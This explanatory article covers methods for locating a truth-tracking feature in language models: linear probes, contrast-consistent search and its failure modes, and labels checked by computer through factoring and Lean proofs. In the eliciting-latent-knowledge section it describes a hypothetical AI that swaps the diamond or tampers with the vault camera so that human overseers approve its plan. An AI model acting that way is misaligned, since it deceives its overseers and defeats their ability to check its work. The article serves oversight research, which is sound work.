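# Using computer-checkable questions to decide which feature in a model tracks the truth

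## The problem: several features look like truth, and few answers can be trusted

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. As it processes a passage, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers and look for patterns in them. They would like to find a feature that tracks truth, meaning a quantity in the activations that is high when the passage is true and low when it is false. With such a feature, they could compare what a model writes with what it has computed internally, even on questions that no person can answer.

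Searches for a feature that tracks the truth have partly succeeded, but more than one feature can look like truth. A model that learns from human writing predicts it better if the model represents both the right answer to a question and the answer people would give. These answers match when people are right, so telling the two features apart requires questions that people get wrong or can't answer. For those questions, we can't rely on human answers to determine what is true. One possible solution is to use questions that are hard to answer but whose answers a computer can easily check.

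### Reading truth with a probe

The basic tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from the model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a text lies along it. If a set of texts is labelled true or false, a simple way to get the weights is to subtract the average activations of the false texts from those of the true texts.

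The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A score below 0.5 means that the probe ranks false items above true ones more often than not.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), Jang, Lee and colleagues applied the averaging recipe to models that had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and reached an AUROC of 0.815. The same probe fell to 0.650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", although the answer being judged was the same. A similar probe for whether a response is safe fell to 0.480. The information was still present, because the scores recovered to 0.802 and 0.891 when the researchers removed from each probe a few directions that vary with the wording of the instruction.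 By contrast, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable directions for truth. Together, these results suggest that models do carry a signal related to truth, but that a probe easily picks up other things along with it.

### Where human labels stop helping

All of this requires labels, which usually come from people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to show how those labels can be wrong. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. An elaborate enough plan could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. Yet the system must represent the tampering internally to predict what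 the camera will show. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting that information out of the system.

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, and to train it on episodes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. A direct translator maps the predictor's internal state onto human concepts. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give the same answer on every episode that people judge correctly, so more episodes of that kind do not help to tell them apart. When people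 label an episode wrongly, a simulator that reproduces their mistake fits the label better than a translator that answers correctly.

A probe fitted to human labels may also track either the truth or a human simulator. Prompting a model with bad labels can also fail to bring out everything it can do. Wen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using a gender-prediction task on which human labels were right only 60% of the time.

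### A search that uses no labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that tries to identify truth without labels. Exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true, so CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two opposite values.

The method turns each of a set of yes-no questions into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations for each. These differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which has nothing to do with truth. CCS uses normalisation that is meant to remove this difference, by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and doing the same for "No". What remains should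 mostly reflect which text is true.

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts its weights to make the following sum, averaged over all the pairs, as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that answered 0.5 to everything would meet this condition, so CCS adds a confidence loss to penalize such answers. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a total loss of 0.01, while one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p(yes) with 1 − p(no) and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5.

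CCS sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "yes", because a probe that gets every answer right can have the same loss as one that gets every answer wrong. Burns and his co-authors sketched a way to settle this without labels, but in their evaluations they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. That choice takes one bit of information from the labels, although CCS is meant to use none.

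Given that bit, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2% over ten datasets, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe with full access to labels. When the prompt contained wrong answers meant to mislead, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly. However, 50% is the wrong baseline for these figures. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) found that probes with random, untrained weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets, helped by the same free choice of which group to call "yes".

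### Why the search can return something else

CCS relies on few features other than truth satisfying its conditions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions perfectly. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question contains the letter k, a probe can output p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The consistency loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The confidence loss is also zero, because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Both losses are at their lowest possible value, and the probe's averaged prediction is h.

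They also proved that flipping both outputs of any probe, from p to 1 − p, on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged, provided the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike. A truth probe can therefore be turned into a probe for anything with the same loss.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express the silly rule or that training will find it. Farquhar and his co-authors therefore ran experiments to see which feature training finds. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods on the reviews fell to 50%. In many of the CCS runs, the probe had instead learned to sort the prompts by the random word, without error.

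When the random word was replaced with "Alice thinks it is positive" (or negative), the methods predicted Alice's opinion. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice, who dislikes capitalism, misclassifying texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on companies and the right answer elsewhere. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. This looks a lot like a human simulator in practice, but it is not quite proof of one, because in the simpler experiment the feature may only track whether two occurrences of the word "positive" match.

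An ordinary probe trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the model's activations did contain the right answer. The label-free methods had no way to select it over other features.

Newer methods have the same problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of them on solutions to school mathematics problems. Adding a remark that some character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

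### Burns's proposal, and where the missing bits could come from

Burns had anticipated that a search like his might find the wrong feature, and in 2022 he proposed finding all the candidates and then choosing among them. He guessed that a future model would consistently represent only a few truth-like features, because few are useful for predicting text. Whether a statement is true and whether a person would believe it are both useful, but whether Bill Gates would believe it rarely is unless the prompt mentions him. If there are only a few such features, one could run CCS, run it again for a feature uncorrelated with the one already found, and repeat until nothing new appears. The model's own assessment should be among the candidates, and picking it out takes little information, since one bit decides between two candidates and three bits decide among eight. Burns imagined needing one to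 three bits, and thought that even needing ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

Farquhar and his co-authors doubt that the list of candidate features is short. Text on the internet comes from people of every political group, culture and superstition, and representing what each of them believes would help a model predict it. Roger ran the repeated search, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and found twenty in a row with only a slight loss of accuracy. Since combinations of these probes often work as well, he concluded that picking out one candidate takes at least twenty bits, which corresponds to about a million candidates. Burns replied that the twenty might be one feature for practical purposes, because if the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different planes will separate them.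 That seems right, since the important number is how many candidates give different answers, which Roger's experiment did not count. But probes that agree on familiar questions could still disagree on unfamiliar ones, so Burns's reply does not show that the list is short either.

Burns wanted to get the remaining bits without labels. He reasoned that on a question far beyond human ability, a feature for what people would say should be near 50/50, while the model's own assessment should be confident. This test works only if the simulated person is ignorant and unsure. People are often confident and wrong, and a feature that represents such a person would pass. Confidence is also a poor sign of truth in a probe. Roger found that CCS probes were so overconfident on new questions that their loss was sometimes higher than that of a probe that always outputs 0.4.

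Verifiable questions would supply the bits more directly. Suppose the model is shown only the product of two large primes and asked whether the smaller prime ends in 7. A person could only guess, but whoever chose the primes knows the answer, and a computer can quickly check it using them. If the model can work out such answers, a feature that tracks truth will score well above 0.5 on a batch of these questions, and a feature that tracks ordinary human opinion will not. If the model can't, both will score near 0.5 and the batch will be useless. The labels come from arithmetic rather than anyone's beliefs, and they also determine which side of the probe means "yes".

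Choosing among eight finished candidates uses the labels to set only three bits, whereas training a probe uses them to set thousands of weights, so the probe can more easily fit whatever happens to accompany correct answers in the labelled set. The number of labels needed to choose depends on how far apart the candidates' accuracies are. The choice can still be wrong. A feature that tracks the beliefs of a simulated person who can run the checker would match the labels as well as one that tracks the truth, and a feature that does best on prime factors may not track the truth in medicine or history.

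As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the whole procedure, which is to list the candidates, choose one using computer-checked answers that people could not have given, and see whether the choice holds elsewhere. The closest experiment is by Canavan and colleagues. They took a large set of probes, which were either random or the directions along which the activations for hard, unlabelled questions vary most. They scored each probe by its AUROC on an easy labelled set of statements about which of two numbers is larger, then combined the probes in a vote that gave more weight to those with higher scores. Under their formula, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5.

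On a set of political claims, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even when prompted about factual correctness. Only combinations built from the directions of greatest variation avoided this. On a set of online comments, those combinations had no such advantage, and no method tested was consistently reliable. The labels in this experiment were trustworthy, but the questions were easy. Everybody knows which of two numbers is larger, so a feature that predicts human answers would get as much weight as one that tracks the truth.

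## Turning a checkable problem into true-or-false labels

Finding an answer can take far more work than checking it. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. He spent too long looking for a trick before he started dividing by small primes, and he ran out of time. The trick is that 8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone who has the two factors can confirm them with one multiplication.

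A probe scores statements as true or false, so it can't use the factorisation directly. The researcher has to turn it into true and false statements and make sure nothing else separates the two groups.

### Certificates and NP

Computer scientists describe a checkable problem by a relation R(x, w), where x is the problem, w is proposed evidence, and R is a test that a computer can run quickly. If w passes the test, it is a certificate for x. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) gives an example for numbers that are not prime, in which R(x, w) holds if w divides x exactly and 1 < w < x. R(8051, 83) holds, so 83 is a certificate that 8051 is not prime.

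"Quickly" means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube. The certificate must be short in the same sense, since otherwise just reading it would take too long.

NP is the class of yes-no questions in which the answer is "yes" exactly when such a certificate exists. P is the class of yes-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most experts believe that some questions in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

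A particular question can be easy even if it belongs to a problem in NP. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ while existing programs still handle the problems we care about. The classes describe how the work grows in the worst case, and 8051 is an easy case of a problem that seems hard in general. Researchers should therefore measure whether people can answer a given question.

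Which problems are too hard for people to solve also changes over time. In 1970, according to Pomerance, factoring a hard 20-digit number was barely possible. In 1994 his own method factored a 129-digit number that a 1976 magazine column had estimated to be safe for 40 quadrillion years. Today's estimates may not last either. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The labels stay correct after such advances, because 83 × 97 will always be 8051, but the assumption that people don't know the answer can go out of date.

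### Why "no" can be harder to certify than "yes"

Suppose someone proposes 89 as a divisor of 8051. The checker divides, finds a remainder of 41 and rejects it. This shows that 89 is not a divisor, but it is very weak evidence that 8051 has no divisors other than 1 and itself, because a "no" requires every possible w to fail.

Some questions do have short certificates for "no", and the class in which every "no" has one is called coNP. The standard example of a problem that seems to lie in NP but not in coNP is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Cook gives this formula:

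(P or Q or R) and (not P or Q or not R) and (P or not Q or S) and (not P or not R or not S)

Setting P and Q to true and R and S to false makes every bracket true, so those four values are a certificate for "yes". To certify "no" for another formula, one must rule out every possible assignment. There are 16 with four variables and about 10³⁰ with a hundred.

A proof can sometimes rule out every assignment at once. For example, a formula that requires both P and not P can be refuted in one line. But researchers conjecture that no proof system has short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula, and Cook notes that this is equivalent to the conjecture that NP and coNP differ.

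A recent advance on satisfiability doesn't help in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long any method must take to solve these formulas, as Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm takes fewer steps than the hypothesis allowed, but only on enormous formulas. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

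Factoring is more convenient because both yes and no answers have short certificates. For example, the answer to "Does 8051 have a divisor greater than 1 and less than 90?" is yes, and the certificate is the divisor 83. If the limit is 80 instead, the answer is no, and the certificate is the complete factorisation, 83 × 97. The checker multiplies the two factors and confirms that both are prime by trying to divide them by 2, 3, 5 and 7, which shows that 8051 has no other divisors except 1 and itself. The same factorisation is enough to label every question about the divisors of 8051. For large factors, a fast primality test replaces the trial divisions.

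Mathematical statements in general are harder to label. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. If Lean accepts a proof of a statement, the statement gets the label "true", and if it accepts a proof of the negation, the statement gets the label "false". For many statements, nobody has found a proof of either kind or knows how long one would have to be. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to settle whether P equals NP with AI agents whose claims had to pass Lean. After about twenty hours, the agents had 457 checked lemmas (small intermediate results) and five refuted claims. The lemmas can be labelled "true" and the refuted claims "false", but "P equals NP" still has no label. Labelling a statement "false" because a search for its proof failed can easily produce wrong labels.

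### Writing true and false statements that match

The factorisation 8051 = 83 × 97 proves the statement "The smaller prime factor of 8051 ends in 3." It also proves that replacing the 3 with 1, 7 or 9 makes the statement false. Replacing it with 4 makes the statement false too, but useless. Odd numbers have no even factors, so a person could reject it without factoring 8051.

With one true statement and three false ones per number, a probe that always answers "false" is right 75% of the time. Keeping only one of the false statements lowers this to 50%. The Lean project would give a more lopsided set, where always answering "true" is right 99% of the time. A probe that gives every item the same score still gets an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the proportions. But with only five false items, a single unusual one affects a fifth of the true-false comparisons used to calculate AUROC.

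Equal numbers are not enough. If most of the true statements in a set mention a 3 and most of the false ones a 7, a probe can score well by detecting the digit. A second number fixes this. The smaller factor of 8131 = 47 × 173 ends in 7, so the two numbers give four statements:

| Statement | x = 8051 | x = 8131 |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller prime factor of x ends in 3 | true | false |
| The smaller prime factor of x ends in 7 | false | true |

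Each number and each digit appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so a rule based only on the number, or only on the digit, labels two of the four statements correctly.

The property itself can also make the answer easy to guess from x. For example, "The two prime factors of x end in the same digit" is false whenever x ends in 3 or 7, because two factors that both end in 1 or both end in 9 have a product ending in 1, and two that both end in 3 or both end in 7 have a product ending in 9. If the primes are large and random, a rule that looks only at the last digit of x will be right about three times in four. Asking for the last digit of the smaller factor avoids this problem, because all four endings remain possible. A product ending in 1, for example, can come from endings of 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. A quick way to look for cues like this is to train a simple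 classifier on the text of the statements, without the model's activations, and see whether it beats chance on new numbers.

Negation needs the same care, because Jang and colleagues found that it can cause a probe to make errors. Half of the statements could use "does not end in", with equal numbers of true and false statements among them. Contrast-consistent search needs pairs in which exactly one statement is true, such as "Does the smaller prime factor of 8051 end in 3? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". "Ends in 3" and "ends in 7" are not a valid pair because both can be false.

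### Keeping the certificate out of the prompt

Statements that give the factors, such as "8051 = 83 × 97" for the true one and a wrong product for the false one, would be simpler, but they do not help rule out a human simulator because a person can check them by multiplying. They also make the model's task easier, because it only has to check the factors rather than find them.

Smaller hints can have the same effect. If the prompt mentions that the larger factor is 97, one division gives the smaller one. Solved examples at the start of a prompt are riskier, because facts that are harmless alone can together reveal the answer. Suppose one example shows that 8051 has no divisor between 1 and 80, and another shows that it has one below 90. The smaller prime factor must then be 83 or 89, and one division decides between them. Cook shows that about log₂ x questions of this kind are enough to find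 the smallest prime factor of any number x, or about 13 for 8051. Examples in a prompt should therefore use different numbers from the statement that follows them.

The certificate also ends up in the text if the model writes out the factors before the point where the researcher records its activations. A person reading the text could then use the factors too. The certificate belongs in a separate file with the label, so that other researchers can rerun the checker on it.

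### Only solved questions get labels

Only answered questions get labels, so the labelled questions are not a random sample. This selection effect depends on how the answers were found. Dividing by small primes works on numbers with a small factor. The trick that solved 8051 works when the two factors are close together, which Pomerance notes is true of only a small fraction of numbers. A set labelled with that trick would contain numbers whose smaller factor is just below their square root. The square root of 8051 is about 89.7, so guessing a nearby prime has a fair chance of success without any real factoring.

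When "yes" and "no" answers are not equally easy to certify, labelling only the certified ones also skews the balance between them. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 formulas, half of them satisfiable, and gives a solver one minute for each. The solver finds satisfying assignments for 450 of the satisfiable formulas but proofs for only 200 of the unsatisfiable ones. Satisfiable formulas then make up 69% of the 650 labelled formulas but only 14% of the 350 unlabelled ones. Discarding 250 of the labelled satisfiable formulas would balance the labels, but the remaining unsatisfiable formulas would still be those with easy proofs. A probe could then separate the two groups by how easy the formulas are to solve. Matching the groups on size and solving time would reduce this problem.

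The same thing happens with research questions. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this was under 10% of the problems the system had attempted. Labels from such a release cover questions an AI system can answer, which helps in finding questions whose answers a similar model knows. But they provide little information about the unsolved problems, which are closer to the uncheckable questions people want to use the chosen feature on.

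A researcher who makes numbers by multiplying chosen primes already knows their factors, so the dataset isn't limited to numbers a solver could factor, though the way the researcher picks the primes can introduce its own bias. In other cases, the researcher can at least report how many questions the solver attempted and how many it left unlabeled.

### What a good labelled question needs

The statement about 8051 is a good illustration but a poor test question. Pupils had only five minutes to factor the number, and a model may remember the answer, which has been in print since 1996. Fresh numbers are easy to make, as there are about 35 million products of two different five-digit primes. Choosing their size is harder, because a number too large for people to factor may also be too large for the model.

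| Requirement | What goes wrong without it | Does the 8051 statement meet it? | How to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | A candidate gains by matching errors | Yes, 83 × 97 settles it | Keep a certificate for every label, including every "false" |
| Both answers | A probe scores well by always giving one answer or by detecting a word | Yes, together with the three statements matched to it | Use each number and each ending equally often in true and false statements |
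| Freshness | The model may recall a published answer | No, the factors are in print | Pick new primes at random after the model's training data ends |
| Known to the model | Every candidate scores near 0.5 | Depends on the model | Find the sizes at which the model's answers beat chance |
| Unknown to people | A human simulator scores as well as a truth feature | No, a person can factor it in minutes | Use larger numbers and measure how often people are right |

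## Labels from proof assistants

Factoring provides certificates for both answers, but only for questions about divisors. A proof assistant extends the method to almost any question mathematicians can state precisely, with a formal proof as the certificate. Mathematicians have used Lean to settle more than 22 million true-or-false questions.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Programming languages give every expression a type. The expression 5 is an integer, for example, and a program that needs text in its place will not run. Lean treats mathematics the same way. Each statement is a type, and its proofs are the expressions, or terms, that have that type. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

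```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The letters p and q stand for any two statements, and h is a proof of "p and q". The theorem is "q and p", and its proof is the pair at the end of the line. The first member is the second half of h, which proves q, and the second member is the first half of h, which proves p. The pair therefore has the type "q and p". With the halves in their original order, it would have the type "p and q", and Lean would reject it.

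A proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "not p" is a function that turns any proof of p into a contradiction.

People rarely write long proofs as terms. They use commands called tactics, which build the term for them, or they let an AI system write the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is safe. Lean translates everything into a much simpler language, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. A mistake in the search or the translation can waste time, but a correct kernel will still reject a bad proof. We still have to trust the kernel, in which bugs are rare but not unknown, and the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended.

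Users can also bypass the kernel's checks. Lean lets them leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or add any statement as an axiom. A tactic called native_decide relies on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel. Bolan and colleagues banned this tactic and allowed only a short list of axioms. They also replayed the proofs through the kernel from scratch and ran them through lean4lean, a separate checker. Labels from Lean need similar precautions if they are to be trusted.

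### Proving or refuting each statement

The labelling procedure searches in both directions:

1. Write the statement in Lean and form its negation.
2. Search for a proof of each, up to a fixed time limit.
3. Label the statement "true" or "false" according to which proof the kernel accepts.
4. If neither search succeeds, set the statement aside as open.

Putting "not" in front of a whole statement, including its assumptions, gives the correct negation. For example, "every prime number is odd" is false because 2 is prime and even, and its negation is "some prime number is not odd". A Lean version would normally list "n is prime" as an assumption and "n is odd" as the conclusion. Negating only the conclusion is an easy mistake, and it gives "every prime number is not odd", which is also false because 3 is prime and odd.

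Failing to find a proof or a counterexample does not justify the opposite label. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes a solver that looks for both. It searched for 120 seconds without finding a counterexample to one false statement, so labelling the statement "true" at that point would have been wrong. With a better method for ruling out impossible cases, it found a counterexample in 0.3 seconds. Some statements would stay open however long the search ran. Lean's axioms, for example, can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

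Even checking a finished proof can take too long. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, collected 870 AI-written proofs that Lean had not finished checking within 60 seconds. Given 600 seconds, Lean finished 797 of them, and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid. The researchers also trained language models to predict the result of Lean's check, and their main system was right 87.8% of the time. These predictions are useful for speeding up the training of AI provers, but they don't guarantee the result, so they shouldn't be used to fill in missing labels.

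A rejected proof doesn't show that the theorem is false. Lean accepted only 9.0% of 27,294 attempts by three AI provers on a set of undergraduate-level theorems. Most of the other attempts were bad proofs, which are easy to write even when the theorem is true.

### Making false statements

Libraries of formal mathematics consist of theorems, so almost all statements taken from them are labelled "true". Negating half of the theorems would balance the set, but the false statements would then be the ones that contain "not".

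Changing an assumption leaves fewer signs that a statement was edited. "If a and b are even, then a + b is even" becomes false if only a has to be even, because 2 + 1 = 3, but the same change leaves "if a and b are even, then a × b is even" true. The edit alone therefore doesn't determine the label, so each altered statement has to go through the prove-or-refute procedure.

The most useful false statements are nearly true. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, tested a probe on statements such as "S₃ is an abelian group". S₃, the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects, is not abelian because the order of two rearrangements can matter. A probe that only detects whether the two terms belong to the same subject would score this statement as true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses varied false versions of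 ordinary facts for a similar reason. For example, "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon" is false but doesn't contain the word "not".

Questions with several candidate answers are another source of labels. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, write a problem in Lean once, with a blank for the answer, and fill the blank with each candidate. Some candidates come from altering a known answer and others from language models that tried the problem. Wrong answers from models are especially useful because a feature that tracks what a model is likely to write may score them highly, while a feature that tracks truth should not.

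If the problem has exactly one answer and the formal statement is faithful, Lean can accept a proof for only one candidate. The others can be labeled "false" once Lean also accepts a proof that the answer is unique. Without that proof, a second candidate might be correct too. Lin and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many children shared 12 sweets if each got 4. The answer is 3, but a faulty translation required only a number that divides 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6. A translation must be wrong if Lean accepts two answers to a question that should have one, and this test caught at least 6.1% of the translations by three programs that write problems in Lean.

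A prover can also fill in a blank by restating the question. If a problem asks for all real x with x² = 4, the prover can answer "the set of all x with x² = 4", and Lean will accept it. Lin and colleagues prevent this by letting the prover propose new answers only when all the candidates are whole numbers or decimals.

### Twenty-two million questions about equations

The Equational Theories Project applied the same question to every pair of items in a list, so nobody had to invent false statements. The mathematician Terence Tao launched it in September 2024, and more than fifty people contributed.

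The questions concern magmas. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second.

Both answers have certificates. In a simple true case from *Rózsa* (2026), the law a ◇ b = a implies ((x ◇ y) ◇ z) ◇ w = x. Applying the first law three times removes w, then z, then y. Birkhoff showed that every true implication has a proof of this kind, a finite chain of substitutions.

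The certificate for a false implication is a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. One counterexample is the set {0, 1}, with x ◇ y equal to 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1 while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0.

The 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times give 22,028,942 questions about whether one law implies another. The project had settled them all by April 2025. Including the trivial cases where a law implies itself, 8,178,279 of the implications (37.12%) are true and 13,855,357 (62.88%) are false.

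Contributors gave Lean proofs that 10,657 implications are true and 586,925 are false, and programs outside Lean derived the rest. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. About 97% of the labels therefore depend on those programs as well as on Lean's kernel. The rules they use are simple, and someone who needs only a few thousand questions can have Lean check a full proof for each.

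The false implications varied widely in difficulty. A set of 524 magmas with at most four elements refuted about 13.6 million of them, but the hardest took months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean to refute. At least 820 have no finite counterexample. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) describes a search through finite magmas as enough to find every false case. Anyone who relied on such a search and labelled the remaining implications "true" would have mislabelled those with no finite counterexample.

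The project also examined which implications hold for finite magmas. One implication and its mirror image remain open. The contributors suspect that the implication is false, but neither case can be labeled without a proof.

### Using the implications to test truth features

The main advantage of this set is that every question has a label, so a random sample of pairs is representative. Labelling only the questions that a solver can answer usually skews a dataset towards easy ones.

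A random sample of implications would still be a poor test. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 hold only in magmas with a single element. Every equation holds in such a magma, so these laws imply all the others. They account for 7.02 million of the true implications, or 86%. A rule that answers "true" exactly when the first law is one of these would be right about 95% of the time without using the second law. Some of these laws are easy to recognise. Any law with x alone on the left and no x on the right is one, because the right-hand side stays the same whatever x is. A probe could seem to track truth when it had only learned to recognise such laws.

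Leaving out these 1,496 as first laws removes the shortcut, but then only about 8% of the remaining implications are true. A researcher can restore the balance by choosing laws in matched groups of four:

| First law | Implies (x ◇ x) ◇ y = y ◇ (x ◇ x)? | Implies x ◇ (x ◇ y) = (x ◇ x) ◇ y? |
|---|---|---|
| x ◇ y = y ◇ x | true | false |
| x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z | false | true |

As with the factoring statements, neither law reveals the answer on its own. A mathematics student could answer these four, so a real test would need harder ones.

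Some models can answer harder questions. Tao and Damek Davis built a contest on the project's results, and Tao announced it in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. Cázares tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 400 hard problems from the contest. It got 59.75% right, recognising 82.6% of the true implications but only 38.0% of the false ones. A prompt with advice and a list of small counterexamples raised its accuracy to 79.25%, but the same prompt did worse than no advice on the contest's official benchmark. The best model on that benchmark got 90.2% of the hard problems right unaided.

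These scores may overstate what a probe can find. The model Cázares tested writes out its reasoning before answering, so a probe applied right after the question can detect only what the model has computed by then. By the end of the reasoning, the text may already contain the certificate.

Another weakness is that the answers have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training. Fresh questions could come from the 57,882 laws that use the operation five times, which the project classified only in part. In *Trace-Tree Magmas*, Zhao et al. (2026) identified 28 more of these laws that hold in some infinite magma but in no finite one with more than one element. The solver by Ma and colleagues could handle routine labelling, since it found accepted certificates for all 1,889 of the contest's public problems without a language model. However, the set would no longer be complete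 if it used new laws.

### Formal statements or ordinary language

The label applies to the formal statement, because the kernel checked that statement. Showing the model the same Lean text therefore avoids translation errors. But most Lean theorems in a model's training data probably came with working proofs, so training would do little to make the model represent whether such a statement is true.

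Lean's conventions can also produce misleading labels. Its library sets 1/0 to 0 so that division is defined everywhere, which makes "1/0 = 0" a theorem. Most people would call that statement false or meaningless, so a feature that tracks human opinion would be marked wrong on this question. But the disagreement is about notation and is no reason to prefer the rival feature on other questions.

Ordinary language is closer to the uncheckable questions on which people want to use the feature, but rewording a theorem can change both its meaning and the model's answer. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) used a language model to reword 103 theorems from Lean's library. In one category, where the rewording replaced connectives such as "if and only if", 7 of the 15 audited versions changed the meaning. Models also changed their answers when the meaning stayed the same. On 43 theorems that all nine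 models had judged correctly in the original wording, an equivalent rewording led DeepSeek V3 to a wrong answer on 2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18.

Thomas and Thomas found the faulty rewordings by looking for versions that most models got wrong after getting the original right. This works well for cleaning a benchmark, but it is risky when the labels need to be trusted. If models share a mistake about some wording, the filter will throw out the questions that would expose it.

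A fixed template is safer, and it works well for implications between laws. For example, "Does every magma that satisfies x ◇ y = y ◇ x also satisfy …?" needs only the second equation filled in. A researcher can then show the model both the English question and the Lean version and check that a candidate feature gives the same answer for each. If a theorem doesn't fit a template, someone who knows the subject has to compare the English and Lean versions.

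### Existing tests of probes

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of truth probes on statements labelled by the full prove-or-refute procedure. The closest use of Lean's results is in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026). Each item in its dataset contains a theorem, a proposed proof and a short explanation in words, with a label recording whether Lean accepts the proof. The paper uses these labels to train and audit a model's activations on the explanation. But a true theorem with a broken proof gets the same label as a false theorem, so a probe that predicts the label tracks whether the proof works, not whether the theorem is true.

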